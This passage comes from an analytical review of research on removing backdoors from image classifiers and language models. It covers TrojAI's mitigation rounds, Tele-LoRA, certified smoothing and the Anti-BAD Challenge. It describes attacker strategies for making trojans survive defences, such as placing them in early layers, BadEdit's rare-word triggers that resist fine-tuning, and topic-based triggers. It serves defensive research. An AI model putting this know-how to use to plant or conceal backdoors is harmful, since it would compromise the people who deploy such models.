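Two papers that share two authors report very different results for FT-SAM on the same dataset, with a patch trigger, a vision transformer and 5% clean data. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues found that it left an attack success rate of 89%, while Gu and colleagues found 1.9%. Differences in settings or in the poisoned models must explain the gap, which is larger than most of the improvements that papers in this field report.

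### Distillation and the independent comparisons

In his AFCEA interview, published by SIGNAL Media as *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'*, Kristopher Reese called training a larger model into a smaller one "a pretty reliable mitigation" for removing some triggers, but he gave no figures.

The published results for NAD vary much more than that. On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues gave it scores of 81% with 10% of the training data, 56% with 1% and 19% with 0.1%, using their own Fidelity measure. Gu and colleagues found that it cut the success rate of a patch trigger on a ResNet to 2.2% but left TrojanNN at 100% on a transformer, and that with filter triggers it reduced clean accuracy to about 29%. Both teams were promoting a rival method, so they had no particular reason to get the best results from NAD.

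Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), who had no method of their own to promote, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences in *SoK* and ran over 3,000 experiments with 16 defences. NAD was one of the two most consistent performers on the easier datasets. But about a quarter of attacks on CIFAR-100 still succeeded after NAD was applied, averaged over the convolutional networks. On ImageNet-1K, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, NAD severely reduced clean accuracy on every architecture.

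Reese described distilling into a fresh, smaller network, whereas NAD keeps the model the same size and starts the student from the poisoned weights. Reese's version might work better, given enough clean data. His claim that distillation removes "some of the triggers" is defensible, but the evidence doesn't support calling distillation in general "reliable".

Dunnett and colleagues tested 16 mitigation methods against eight attacks in 122,236 experiments that varied the dataset, the architecture and the amount of data. Performance varied considerably between settings, and most of the newer methods were not substantially better than two early ones. In experiments by Abad and colleagues, only one defence worked on ImageNet-1K. It screens the training data before training, but TrojAI's defender never sees that data.

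Neither comparison includes SEAM, ETF-FT or MergeGuard. Most of the evidence for those methods, as for the field as a whole, comes from small, easy image collections. Over 73% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed were tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, and fewer than half of the papers reported clean accuracy. The TrojAI rounds were stricter on this point, because computing their fidelity metric requires clean accuracy.

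### Attackers who know the defence

An *adaptive attacker* knows which defence the model will face and designs the trojan to survive it. Only about 58% of the defences in Abad and colleagues' review were tested against such an attacker, and those tests cover only the attacks the researchers thought to try.

Gu and colleagues tested ETF-FT against an attacker who trained the poisoned model with a symmetric last layer from the start, leaving no distortion to remove. ETF-FT still cut the attack success rate from 90.7% to 2.6%. This is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on finding a distorted last layer, probably because the new random weight vectors in that layer force the rest of the network to change anyway.

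SEAM did less well against Adaptive-Blend, an attack that makes the network represent triggered and clean images similarly. SEAM reduced ASR from about 98% to about 22%, compared with a reduction to 2% or 3% for ordinary attacks on the same dataset. Zhu and colleagues concede that an attacker could defeat SEAM by building the trojan as a separate network alongside the main one, though a buyer who inspected the architecture would probably notice.

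A trojan in the early layers is more worrying, because SEAM leaves those layers largely intact and MergeGuard assumes that the trojan is near the output. An attacker who has read both papers could deliberately place the trojan there.

NIST trained the models for the mitigation rounds before the teams submitted their software, so the trojans weren't designed with the submitted defences in mind. The scores may therefore overstate how well a defence would work against an attacker who designed a trojan to resist it.

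### Repairs and defences with guarantees

Boston University's network repair method applies to networks built from ReLU functions, which return zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into regions and behaves as a linear function within each. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) describes how to build a small auxiliary network, called a patch, for the region around an input that the network gets wrong. The method is guaranteed to find a patch for any such input. The combined network provably gives the right answer on that input, and its outputs far from the region stay exactly the same.

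This would protect clean accuracy very well, but someone has to supply the faulty input. *PRUNE* (2025) defines network repair in general as starting from inputs that the model gets wrong, together with their correct labels. For a trojan, those inputs are pictures containing the trigger, which the defender rarely has. Pictures of the same sticker in a thousand different street scenes may also fall into many different regions, and a patch for one scene may not cover the next. The Boston team later extended the approach to larger regions, but the programme's final report gives no ASR for either version.

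*Certified defences* aim for a guarantee that needs no knowledge of the trigger and holds against every attack up to a stated strength, including adaptive ones. The best-known technique is *randomised smoothing*. In its backdoor version, the defender trains many copies of a model, each on a training set with fresh random noise added to the images, and lets the copies vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the winning class and the runner-up get shares p₁ and p₂ of the vote, then changes to the training images can't alter the result as long as their total size stays below

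(σ ÷ 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the total size is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes.

With σ = 1 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the limit is 1.28. A 3×3 patch that switches 27 colour values from 0 to 1 has a size of √27, or about 5.2, so a single poisoned image would exceed the limit. Raising σ extends the guarantee, but the added noise obscures more of the image and lowers clean accuracy. The defender also has to train hundreds or thousands of models on the original training data, which rules out this kind of certificate under TrojAI's assumptions.

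## The language-model round and the trojans that remained

The repairs that did best on image classifiers changed the weights drastically and then used clean images to restore accuracy. Teams in the language-model round could not easily copy this because they were given no prompts, one hour per model and only one poisoned model to practise on. SRI responded with Tele-LoRA, which predicts a repair for each new model instead of training one.

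### Predicting a repair from ordinary sentences

Lin, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *TeleLoRA*, start from *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a cheap way of changing a language model. Most of the model's weights are in linear layers, which multiply the incoming activations x by a matrix W and add a constant b. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has almost 17 million weights in W. Tele-LoRA's version of LoRA leaves them alone and inserts a small correction:

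y = W(I + VᵀU)x + b

Here, I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and U and V have r rows each. U reduces the incoming activations to r numbers, and V turns those numbers into an adjustment to the activations before W acts on them. With r = 20, SRI's setting for the trojan tests, a layer of this size needs 163,840 new numbers, about 1% of the number in the original layer.

A developer normally finds U and V by training on examples of the desired behaviour. To remove a trojan this way, the defender would need prompts that contain the trigger, paired with proper answers, but has none. Tele-LoRA therefore trains a second network, a generator, on models for which such examples exist. The generator takes a new model's activations on ordinary sentences (about 50 are often enough) and outputs U and V for each layer.

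The generator uses the same kind of order-independent network as PSMA, SRI's method for images, so the order of a model's neurons doesn't matter. One generator serves all layers of a given type, which lets it work on models of different depths and widths. Reese and colleagues report that it has only 30,000 learnable parameters. It often works better in small steps, so the software can apply a tenth of the predicted change, measure the activations again, and repeat three to ten times. The software then merges the correction into W, so the repaired model runs as fast as the original.

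The training data is the weak point, because only one of the eight language models SRI used to train the generator, the poisoned Llama model from NIST, had a trojan. For the others, SRI used *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, instead of triggers. SRI attached a trigger or a jailbreak to each of 1,000 questions per model and trained the generator to make the model answer as a clean model would answer the question alone.

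Jailbreaks are a doubtful substitute for trojans. Reese and colleagues themselves explain that the same jailbreaks tend to work on different models, whereas each trojan has its own trigger and behaviour. *BackFlush* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, makes a similar criticism of Locphylax, a method that plants artificial triggers and unlearns them in the hope of removing the original trojan too. Tele-LoRA also reads activations on sentences that don't trigger the trojan. If those activations contain no trace of it, the generator can only learn a general resistance to strange text in prompts.

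SRI's separate jailbreak experiment does show that the generator can combine what it learns from several models. Lin and colleagues trained each of eight models on a different set of five jailbreaks, then tested all eight on all 40. They measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model finds the desired answers more likely. Tele-LoRA reached 10.96, compared with 11.31 for separate LoRA training on each model's own five jailbreaks and 11.86 for training on all of them together. The improvement is small, and perplexity doesn't measure how many jailbreaks the models would have resisted.

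### The leaderboard

Reese and colleagues reproduce a leaderboard with seven entries, the latest from 23 December 2024. The last column below is an estimate from the published averages, and the first row is a calculated baseline, not an entry.

| Entry | ASR after mitigation | MMLU, poisoned models | MMLU, clean models | Fidelity | Share of trojan removed (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every model unchanged | about 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0% |
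| Perspecta | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.520 | 18% |
| TrinitySRITrojAI | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.507 | 27% |
| NIST's example software | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.455 | 5% |
| Second SRI-led entry | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.447 | 3% |
| Perspecta-IUB | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.418 | 3% |
| TrinitySRITrojAI-SBU | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.298 | 48% |
| PL-GIFT | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.224 | 24% |

Lin and colleagues identify the winner as Perspecta, the leaderboard's name for Peraton's team, but don't describe its method. The results they report for Tele-LoRA match the second entry's to two decimal places, so that entry was almost certainly Tele-LoRA.

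The winner's margin over doing nothing is only 0.09. The inferred split of 12 poisoned and 9 clean models behind that baseline can also be used to estimate how much of the trojans each entry removed. Perspecta's average fidelity of 0.520 across 21 models gives a total of 10.9. If the models started with the MMLU scores that NIST's example software left them with, Perspecta's clean models kept 98% of their performance and contributed 8.8 of that total. The 12 poisoned models contributed the other 2.1, an average of 0.18 each. Perspecta would have scored about the same by repairing two poisoned models perfectly and leaving the other ten alone, and the averages can't rule out that it did roughly that.

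These estimates are approximate, because averaging ratios is not the same as dividing averages. They are probably close, though. Working backwards from each of the seven entries suggests that the trojans originally worked on 76% to 81% of triggered prompts, and NIST's three target rates average 75%.

Tele-LoRA removed more of the trojans than Perspecta did but came second because it lowered the clean models' MMLU scores by about 14%. On poisoned models alone, its fidelity was about 0.24, compared with Perspecta's 0.18, so it was the better choice for someone who already knew a model was poisoned. The overall gap between the two entries is equivalent to about a quarter of one model's score, which is too small to show which method is better.

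Lin and colleagues claim that Tele-LoRA had the best remaining attack success rate (ASR), although two entries that had ruined their models had lower rates. Ordinary LoRA training on the same examples left an ASR of 0.45, so the generator did help. But the test models came from Llama and Gemma base models that SRI had also used in training, so the round didn't test whether Tele-LoRA works on an unfamiliar architecture.

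The two entries at the bottom are the most discouraging because they badly damaged the models without fully removing the trojans. TrinitySRITrojAI-SBU had the lowest ASR, but its models still produced the attacker's behaviour on about 40% of triggered prompts, and its MMLU score of 0.25 is no better than guessing. PL-GIFT did similar damage and left more of the trojans in place, even though it ran for an average of 54 minutes per model, close to the limit.

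PSMA's fidelity of 0.94 in the image round is much higher, but PSMA, unlike Tele-LoRA, had 144 poisoned classifiers to learn from and access to the triggered input.

Later teams may have done better, but no later standings have been found. NIST's *Results*, a guide to the leaderboard, links to archived standings only for Rounds 0 to 9, which were earlier detection rounds. Reese and colleagues were still using the December 2024 table in January 2026. NIST has since released the 21 test models, so outsiders can now measure the results for each one, though the test is no longer blind.

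### What a weakened trojan can still do

How useful a partial repair is depends on what the attacker wants. If the trojan inserts advertisements into answers, Tele-LoRA's average result would remove only about a quarter of them. An attacker who needs the trojan to work only once can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At the success rate of 0.59 that remains after Tele-LoRA, three attempts give the attacker a 93% chance. Even at 0.07, the rate PSMA achieved on images, 20 attempts give a 77% chance. Real attempts may not be independent, since a trojan could fail on the same kinds of prompt every time, but Reese and colleagues warn that a low ASR can be enough when a model has many users or the trigger appears often.

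A weakened trojan might also be harder to find. Reese and colleagues report two experiments on this, using models that NIST had trained but left out of detection rounds because their trojans worked too rarely. They scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

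The first experiment used models that answer questions about a passage of text. Most of the weak trojans scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on the round's measure of attack success, while the official round required more than 0.75. The researchers ran every detector that teams had submitted up to March 2024. The median loss of AUC was under 0.05, so the detectors still worked well on trojans that rarely succeeded.

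The second experiment tested the best detector from each team on 12 language models. Four of these detectors had been perfect on the official test set, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. On the 12 models, where every trigger worked less than 95% of the time, their results varied widely, and the worst did roughly as well as chance. An AUC from so few models is imprecise, but a drop from perfect to roughly chance is hard to dismiss. It is odd that the language-model detectors declined more, since a "weak" trigger in this experiment only had to fall below 95%.

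How easily a trojan can be detected may depend more on where the attacker's response appears in the poisoned training examples than on the trojan's attack success rate (ASR). In another study, Reese and colleagues trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that detect signs of a trojan in a language model's activations. The probes reached an average AUC of 0.998 when the response came immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later. Trojans with a higher ASR were somewhat easier to detect in the first group but slightly harder in the second.

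None of these experiments tested repaired models. The trojans in the low-ASR study were weak from the start, whereas a repaired model started with a strong trojan and then had its weights changed again. That second change might hide the trojan's traces or add new ones. Until somebody tests this, an owner would be wise to run detectors before trying a repair and to keep a copy of the original model.

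Unlike NIST, a company that repairs a model it downloaded doesn't know the trigger. It can measure how much the repair lowers the model's MMLU score but not how much of the trojan remains, so it can't check whether the remaining risk is below any limit it sets.

### The programme's verdict

Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows how to remove a trojan completely without harming the model's normal performance. They describe TrojAI's mitigation work as only an initial look at the problem.

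One reason they give is that most existing defences are rules of thumb that vary from task to task, so attackers who adapt can break them. They call for methods with provable guarantees and a better theory of why some trojans are hard to remove. They also found that clean models can have "natural trojans", weaknesses that come from ordinary training but look like planted ones. For example, a model that learns to associate cows with grass may respond to grass much as a poisoned model responds to its trigger. This makes it harder to test whether a repair is complete, because a suspicious response that remains may never have been part of the planted trojan.

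The attacks that Reese and colleagues survey suggest that removal will get harder. BadEdit, a method by Li and colleagues, plants a trojan by editing a language model's weights directly and needs only 15 clean examples with their poisoned counterparts. It uses rare words as triggers, partly so that a later user's fine-tuning on clean text won't overwrite the trojan. Grimes and colleagues planted trojans that respond to a topic, such as computer science, rather than a fixed phrase. These triggers are harder to pin down than those in the mitigation round, which were all fixed words or phrases. Reese and colleagues also list larger models, reasoning models and AI agents among the areas that TrojAI covered only partly or not at all.

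They judge individual methods more generously than the published evidence supports. They call SEAM and ETF-FT promising and write that both "seemed to do well against our Fidelity metric", but they give no score for either from a mitigation round. The Perspecta-IUB entry, from the Indiana University group that developed SEAM, scored slightly worse than doing nothing. The leaderboard doesn't list the method behind that entry, so the score isn't evidence for or against SEAM.

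They recommend that organisations check where their data and models come from, filter inputs while the model runs, and keep monitoring its behaviour, because no single safeguard is enough. None of these steps depends on trojan removal working.

### A later contest with higher scores

The team AIST_ICT won the Anti-BAD Challenge, which announced its results in February 2026, with a score of 90.98 out of 100 for removing backdoors from language models. This result seems better than those from TrojAI's language-model round, but the Anti-BAD task was easier in several ways.

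According to the Anti-BAD Challenge's *Starter Kit*, teams received three backdoored models for each of six tasks. The three models for each task had the same architecture, from families such as Llama and Qwen. The challenge's *Call for Participation* states that the organisers poisoned each one with a different, undisclosed method. Two tasks involved generating text, two classifying English text, and two classifying text in more than 35 languages.

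As in TrojAI, the defenders had no training data, no knowledge of the triggers and no clean version of the model. Unlike TrojAI's teams, they could see the test inputs, including those with triggers, and they submitted the models' answers instead of repaired models. According to the Anti-BAD Challenge's *Tasks and Application Scenarios*, they also had clean and poisoned examples for a separate set of models during a practice phase. They had far more time than TrojAI's teams, with up to 24 hours for their code to reproduce the results on a single high-end graphics processor.

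Having three models matters most because, if each has a different backdoor, averaging their weights dilutes all three backdoors while keeping the abilities the models share. The organisers supplied this *weight averaging* as a baseline. For each task, they also scored a reference model trained without a backdoor.

| Task | Winner | Clean reference | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 | 90.86 | 87.29 | 91.20 |
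| Generation 2 | 92.43 | 89.44 | 92.87 |
| Classification 1 | 95.49 | 88.15 | 75.73 |
| Classification 2 | 95.83 | 91.86 | 75.20 |
| Multilingual 1 | 95.08 | 96.82 | 89.47 |
| Multilingual 2 | 76.21 | 71.14 | 62.44 |
| Overall | 90.98 | 87.45 | 81.15 |

The generation tasks are the most similar to TrojAI's language-model round, and on both, plain averaging did slightly better than the winner. TrojAI teams received one suspect model at a time, but they could have tried something similar because Meta and Google publish the clean originals of the models that NIST poisoned. SRI used clean base models, but only to write the answers for Tele-LoRA's training examples. *BackFlush* points out that defences based on merging usually need a clean model with a compatible architecture, and can't guarantee complete removal even with one.

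The winner's 76.21 on the second multilingual task may reflect the task's difficulty rather than surviving backdoors, since even the clean reference scored only 71.14. The results table uses the geometric mean of usefulness and mitigation, although the contest's task description gives a different formula, usefulness minus attack success rate. If mitigation means the share of attacks that fail, the table can't distinguish a model with no working backdoor that is right 58% of the time from one that is always right on clean inputs but lets 42% of attacks through, because both would score about 76.

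Weight averaging also shows that practice results can be very misleading. It scored 89.86 and 88.26 on the two English classification tasks in the practice phase, but 75.73 and 75.20 when the organisers brought in new models. The clean references' scores fell by only two to four points, so harder questions explain little of weight averaging's drop.
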